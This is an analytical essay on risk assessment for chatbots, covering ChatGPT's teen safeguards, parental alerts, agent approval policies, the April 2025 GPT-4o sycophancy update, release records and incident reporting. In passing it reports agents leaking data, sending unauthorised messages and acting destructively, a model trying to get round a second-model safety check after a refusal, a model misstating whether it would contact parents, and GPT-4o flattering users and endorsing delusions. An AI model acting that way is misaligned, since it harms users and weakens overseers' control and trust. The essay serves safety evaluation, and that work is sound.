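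An adult might type "I'm 13" while writing a story or asking on a child's behalf, which is a good reason not to reclassify an account because of one sentence. It might be better to apply the teen rules to that conversation right away and leave the account unchanged until there is more evidence. A real 13-year-old would be protected immediately, and an adult writing a story would lose very little.

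Even a correct age estimate has limited value if everyone under 18 gets the same treatment. The Institute found no meaningful difference between replies to 13-year-olds and replies to 17-year-olds. After the launch, replies to the same mental health prompts were about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, so a frightened 13-year-old might not understand them.

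### Parental controls and alerts

Parents can link their account to a teenager's and set Quiet Hours, during which ChatGPT shuts down. This locks the teenager out and leaves nothing in the chat for them to delete, but testers got round it by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI could fix that by following the parent's schedule instead of the device's clock. A larger gap is harder to fix. The controls do nothing for teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account, and a teenager can unlink at any time.

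Parents with linked accounts can also receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September, eating disorders. On the new accounts that produced no alerts, the Institute's testers had posed as teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour and made explicit disclosures from early on.

OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The Institute replied that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion, but it didn't say how many were in each group. Only accounts that had finished linking can show whether the alerts work, so the evidence is weaker than "more than a dozen accounts" suggests. Still, the objection doesn't explain all of the missing alerts.

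The Institute's longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. The Institute infers from this that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. The results fit that explanation, but four alerts are too few to establish it. None of the alerts showed when the conversation had taken place. In the Institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

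Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that the new version doesn't act very differently from the old one, and that parents won't be able to see this. If he is right, the announcement could reduce safety by persuading parents to watch less closely, as BIC feared its lighters might.

Even an alert that works can do harm. One of the testers' characters, a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father, told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. An automatic email to the linked parent could make her situation much worse. Developers could let teenagers name another trusted adult, but an abusive parent who controls the account might block that. In another test, ChatGPT told a teenager that it wouldn't contact parents, even though alerts were on. Before teenagers disclose something, they should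 know who may be told about it.

### Reminders and disclaimers

ChatGPT's break reminders interrupt a long session and suggest stopping. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The timer apparently measured the length of each chat, so a teenager could use ChatGPT all evening without a reminder by starting new chats. Counting time across chats would fix this, but the teenager could still ignore the reminder.

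Homework reminders in ChatGPT are only suggestions, and they didn't stop testers who were determined to get the answer. A reminder appeared in 91% of the test runs in which a tester asked for a finished assignment with the tutoring mode off, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time. The testers had already decided to ask for the answer, so this doesn't show how many real students would change their minds.

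Disclaimers at the bottom of the screen are the weakest safeguard. They can work better inside the answer, right where the danger comes up. For example, a warning that sodium bromide is poisonous to eat, placed right after the words "sodium bromide", requires little of readers and alerts even those who saw no risk. Some laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, which helps keep users from mistaking it for a person but doesn't protect them from a wrong dose.

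### When an agent should ask first

An AI agent can send messages, spend money and delete files, so a vague instruction can cause damage before the user has read anything. If there are two Annas, an agent told to "Pay Anna's invoice" could pay the wrong one. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that requires them to stop and get the user's approval before certain actions, such as some purchases or messages. In its tests on ambiguous office tasks, OpenAI counted misaligned outcomes, which are unintended results such as leaked data or unauthorised payments.

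| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for Sol but made little difference to Astra. Astra without the policy did much better than Sol with it, which fits the engineers' preference for design over guards. But newer models aren't always more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

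The OpenAI results for Sol and Astra don't measure how well people use the approval step. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 400 is a mistake. The user will see a bad request about once every ten days, after hundreds of harmless ones, and may well approve it out of habit. Browser warnings give some idea of the problem. In a large 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, which usually turn out to be harmless, but fewer than a quarter of malware warnings.

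Developers can reduce habitual approval by asking less often and making each request specific. "Pay £4,200 to Anna Kowalska, whom you have never paid before?" is harder to approve absent-mindedly than "Continue?" Laughery and Wogalter mention a punch press that runs only if the operator presses two switches, one with each hand, so that no fingers can be under the piston. An agent's closest equivalent may be to delay a payment for an hour so that the user can cancel it, which protects even people who approve everything.

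Another option is to have software do the checking. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes Auto-review, in which a second model blocks commands that it judges unsafe. This avoids relying on a user who may get bored, but the first model may try to get round the check. In a test that began just after a refusal, Sol tried to do so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. A second model also can't determine which Anna the user meant, so agents still need to ask the user such questions.

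### What the safeguards cost

Stricter safeguards can fail people who need help. OpenAI's new limits bar teenagers from getting answers to practical questions about security systems, which might prevent a 16-year-old whose former boyfriend is stalking her from learning how to set up a door alarm. Developers can sometimes improve safety and usefulness together. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely overall than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. Fixed rules that apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", as OpenAI describes its limits on past attacks, can't make exceptions for harmless requests. A historian can find the same facts in a library, so the rule does them little harm, but others can find them there too, which limits how much the rule can prevent.

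Safeguards that depend on detection also reduce privacy, because software has to examine conversations to find a crisis and activity patterns to estimate age. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI passed over 200 cases to law enforcement agencies. That is very few for a product with a billion weekly users, but people may confide less if they think a message could reach the police or their parents. Teenagers also lose privacy because OpenAI trains its models on their chats unless they or a parent opt out. None of these safeguards requires this training, so OpenAI could end it without making anyone less safe.

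Much of the burden of protecting children falls on adults. The Institute wants OpenAI to treat everyone who hasn't verified their age as under 18. This would cover a 13-year-old who registers as 19, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to prove their age or accept the teen version. Even under the more selective approach, if 900 million of a billion users were adults and the system misjudged 1% of them, nine million adults would get the teen version. They could leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, but some people have good reason not to do that.

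Another objection is that treating all adults as fragile is disrespectful as well as annoying, because they are entitled to take risks with their own health, read about violence and enjoy a chatbot's company. This objection applies strongly to refusals but only weakly to many of the changes described here. A competent adult loses nothing of value when a chatbot never claims to be human, states plainly that a chemical is poisonous and doesn't ask for an App Store rating during a crisis. Developers can make those changes for everyone without knowing their ages. They then need to estimate age only where adults and children should get different answers, as with sexual content, so a wrong estimate does less harm.

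## Deciding on release and revising the analysis afterwards

Safeguards can't remove every risk, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. Under ISO's medical device standard, the maker writes its criteria for acceptable risk into a plan at the start, including criteria for harms whose probability nobody can estimate. If a risk still fails the criteria after the maker has applied every practicable safeguard, the maker can proceed only by showing that the device's benefits outweigh that risk. Before release, people with the necessary authority check that the maker followed the plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable and that a system for collecting reports is ready. Their conclusions go into a file that links each hazard to its risk estimate and safeguards.

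The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also specifies who may accept a risk. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a serious risk needs approval from a more senior official, and a high risk needs approval from the head of acquisition for that branch of the forces. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

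For a home assistant that suggests challenges to children, the record could fit on half a page. The figures here are invented:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant reads out a challenge that could cause an electric shock |
| Criterion, fixed before testing | At most one injury a year among 5 million children |
| Estimate with web search | Five a year |
| Estimate with a list checked by staff | One in 20 years |
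| Weakest assumption | Staff rarely overlook a dangerous challenge |
| Decision | Release, signed by the head of product safety, with reasons and any dissent |
| Reopen if | Anyone finds a dangerous challenge on the list or reports an injury |

AI developers publish something similar for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, for example, links the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity to stronger protections. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on such risks. For harms to its own users, OpenAI publishes scores without pass marks, and it doesn't name the person who accepted the risk or give the arguments against release.

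Companies have a reason to avoid such records, since a plaintiff's lawyer could read one to a jury. But without a record, outsiders must rely on conflicting accounts. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture is broken, according to a summary on the same site as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI says it continues to improve its safety measures. Outsiders can't judge from either statement whether a particular release was justified.

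### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained one bad release decision in unusual detail. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback and memory. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of reply that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

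| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Live trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety tests able to block a launch | Mostly malicious users; OpenAI also tested answers on suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
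| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "slightly off" |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the process | None |

OpenAI's description of the third check bears directly on the charge that developers neglect ordinary users. It wrote that the tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process. This description covers only one company in spring 2025, before it added tests for mental health and for teenagers.

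The live trial was misleading because people tend to like being agreed with. If the model tells a man that his delusion is true and he gives the reply a thumbs-up, the trial counts him as a satisfied user. The measure OpenAI relied on when it decided to launch could therefore improve as the hazard grew.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but hadn't told its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results from automated tests and the live trial. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and live trial over the testers.

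In OpenAI's defence, "slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that cancelled an update whenever a tester felt uneasy would rarely release anything. But OpenAI could have tested the complaint, for example by giving the old and new versions the same 200 messages from people with reckless plans and counting how many plans each version endorsed. The old version was still in service, so a week's delay would have done little harm.

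The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the model reached a very large number of people even in a few days.

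OpenAI then promised to make hallucination, deception, reliability and personality formal grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish known limitations with smaller updates. It also planned an early trial for people who volunteer to give feedback. Those volunteers will probably be keen and knowledgeable, so the trial is unlikely to include many confused users.

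OpenAI also acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and hadn't made a primary focus. In hazard analysis terms, the list of uses drawn up in the first step was out of date. Scheduling a review of that list might have helped more than testing the old uses again.

### GPT-6 Luna and the record of its predecessor

In October 2026 GPT-6 Luna reached ChatGPT's free users. OpenAI published the system card for it and GPT-6 Sol on 7 October, with a section on users under 18. The baseline for judging the new model is GPT-5.6 Luna, which arrived in August along with OpenAI's first published under-18 scores. These are the August scores from OpenAI, where higher is better:

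| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18: dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods | 0.725 | 0.857 |
| Under 18: sexual content | 0.962 | 0.984 |
| Under 18: eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.810 |
| Under 18: emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Under 18: self-harm | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Under 18: gore | 0.832 | 0.867 |
| Simulated users: mental health | 0.991 | 0.977 |
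| Simulated users: emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.965 |
| Simulated users: self-harm | 0.967 | 0.911 |

GPT-5.6 Luna did much better on eating disorders, but with simulated users discussing self-harm, the share of its replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% to 8.9%. OpenAI's comment on the self-harm result discusses only Sol, whose performance declined similarly. The company promised to investigate why its live experiments hadn't shown the same decline, and the answer would help in evaluating the next Luna.

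A lower score for GPT-6 Luna on one of these tests wouldn't by itself show that the release was wrong, because the drop could be chance. But "no statistically significant difference" isn't reassuring if the test is small, because a small test can easily miss a real drop. OpenAI's August results suggest that the under-18 tests may be small. OpenAI reported no significant differences from the GPT-5.5 models, although the eating disorder score had risen by 17.5 points. If that statement covers the eating disorder test, and OpenAI used a standard comparison of two independent samples at the 5% level, the test had fewer than about 50 cases. With 48 cases, a real fall from 0.81 to 0.71 would be significant only about one time in five. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, and a different statistical method would change this estimate.

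Small declines can also add up. If each new model scores three points below the last and no single drop is significant, five releases will lower the score by 15 points without triggering an objection. Setting a fixed minimum score would prevent this, as would comparing each new model with the best earlier one.

A developer can reasonably accept a weaker model if another safeguard compensates for it. In August, Sol scored 0.914 on disallowed sexual content, down from 0.970, and OpenAI pointed to an extra filter meant to keep graphic erotic content from users. Residual risk depends on the whole product, so the filter should count, but the developer needs to measure its effect separately. Likewise, a developer shouldn't rely on parental alerts in its risk estimate until tests show that they reach the parent.

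The Youth AI Safety Institute published its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens on the same day as OpenAI's card. It reported that ChatGPT fell below the 95% threshold it had set on three of the five harms it treats as "Red Lines". Fowler (2026) presented the Institute's results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* and called for ChatGPT to be for adults only until OpenAI fixes the problems. The threshold is a judgement, not a figure derived from injuries, but readers can see what counted as failure. The tests ended before GPT-6 Luna's release, so someone would have to repeat them to learn whether the new model does better.

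### Hearing from people who don't know that anything went wrong

OpenAI caught the GPT-4o problem partly through user feedback. When users don't realise an answer was wrong, the report has to come from someone else, such as the doctors who recognised the bromide poisoning. A complaint form should therefore work without an account and accept a plain description from a relative, teacher or doctor who has never seen the conversation. "Someone was hurt after following an answer" is a better label than "Report a policy violation", because a confused person won't know the policy. Poison centres and emergency departments need a direct contact at the company.

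Developers also need to read conversations that nobody complained about, but random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare hazards. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous answer about a dose. Reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations have less than a 10% chance of finding one. If one conversation in 500 concerns changing a dose, and all the dangerous answers are in that group, then one in 200 of those conversations contains a dangerous answer. Reading 1,000 of them should turn up about five. Developers still need a smaller random sample to find hazards that nobody has thought to search for.

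This review can be less intrusive than existing checks for violence. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reads conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and can ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police. At the time, OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. Someone checking for wrong doses is judging the chatbot, so they don't need to know who the user is. Software can remove names first, and the company can limit how many messages each reviewer sees, record every access and delete the copies after a fixed period. Some users will still object and should be able to opt out, though that will make the sample less representative.

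Developers can also use past conversations to assess the next model before release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays earlier conversations, with privacy protections, to a model it hasn't yet released. The test therefore includes real users' wording. However, those users were responding to an older model, so a replay is better at showing the new model's next reply than how a whole conversation with it would have gone.

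### When to reopen the analysis

A developer should reopen the analysis, even without statistical evidence, when it changes the model or adds a feature such as memory, when a new group starts using the product, or when a near miss reveals a hazard that isn't on the list. For example, a customer who puts the model into a teddy bear brings in a new group of users, even if the model stays the same.

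For known hazards, the maker can use its estimate of harm to set the trigger for revising the analysis. Suppose it expects five shocks a year from a dangerous dare. If the shocks are independent, ten or more would happen by chance in only about 3% of years, so ten is a sensible point to start doubting the estimate. But if only one shock in ten is reported to the maker, it should expect half a report a year. Three or more reports would then be surprising, with a probability of about 1.4%, while a year with none would have a probability of 61%, so the maker could conclude very little from it. The maker has to choose the trigger before the reports arrive, because afterwards each one is easy to explain away.

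One credible report of a severe new hazard should be enough for the developer to act. The developer can restrict the feature while it investigates, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions before the full withdrawal.

### Reports to an outside body

American medical device makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, even if the cause was a user's error. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Neither kind of report is an admission of fault.

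The EU has a partial equivalent, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice sets deadlines for developers who follow it. California's frontier AI act also requires incident reports, but for events such as loss of control over a model that injures someone, so an ordinary case of bad medical advice wouldn't qualify.

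| | FDA device reports | EU code of practice | OpenAI's planned community safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | FDA, which publishes many reports in a database | AI Office | The public |
| Trigger | Possible role in a death or serious injury, or a dangerous malfunction | Serious incident involving the model, including a death | The calendar |
| Usual deadline | 30 days; 5 working days in urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 15 for serious harm to health | Every six months |
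| Who decides what to include | Regulator | Law and code | OpenAI |

OpenAI plans to publish its first report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company has promised anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but hasn't listed any metrics. When it disclosed the referrals, it gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. Bot Mutiny adds that it gave no count of adults wrongly placed in the teen version. The report will focus on violence prevention and "other community safety issues". That phrase could include wrong doses and delusions, but OpenAI hasn't committed to covering them.

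An outside body would also need both sides of the conversation. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, OpenAI passed on information about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter to a hazard analysis because they are the part the developer can change.

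Many adverse events involving medical devices go unreported, and the FDA warns that its database can't be used to work out how often a device causes harm. Reporting is harder for a chatbot developer, which rarely learns that a user has died and can't report every conversation about suicide. But it could be required to report each death or serious injury that a family, doctor or court tells it about, along with the chatbot's relevant replies and what the developer changed in response.

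### A checklist for outsiders

An outsider can answer each question with yes, partly, no or "not stated", and record the supporting document and its date. The right-hand column lists evidence too weak to justify a yes.

| Question | Not enough for a yes |
|---|---|
| **Users:** Does the assessment describe people who don't know the danger, people who are exploring and people who misunderstand the system? | A general reference to "misuse" |
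| Does it include children below the minimum age, people in crisis, and users of other companies' products built on the model? | Terms of use that forbid them |
| **Hazards:** Does it trace how a harmless-looking request could lead to injury, including over a long conversation? | A list of forbidden topics |
| Does it estimate probability and severity separately for each group, with a range? | One average for all users |
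| **Tests:** Did people from these groups take part, or did the developer check its simulated users against real people? | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| Did the tests measure what people understood and did next, and count harmful refusals? | Scores for replies alone |
| **Safeguards:** Do the main ones still work if the user ignores warnings and gives a false age? | A disclaimer |
| Did the developer test the whole product, including alerts and crisis routing? | Tests of the bare model |
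| **Release:** Did the developer fix pass marks before seeing the results? | "Comparable to the previous model" |
| Is there a record of who accepted the remaining risk, why, and who disagreed? | "We decided to launch" |
| **Afterwards:** Can a confused user, a relative or a doctor report harm easily? | A thumbs-down button |
| Do stated events reopen the analysis, and does an outside body receive reports of serious harm? | A promise to keep monitoring |
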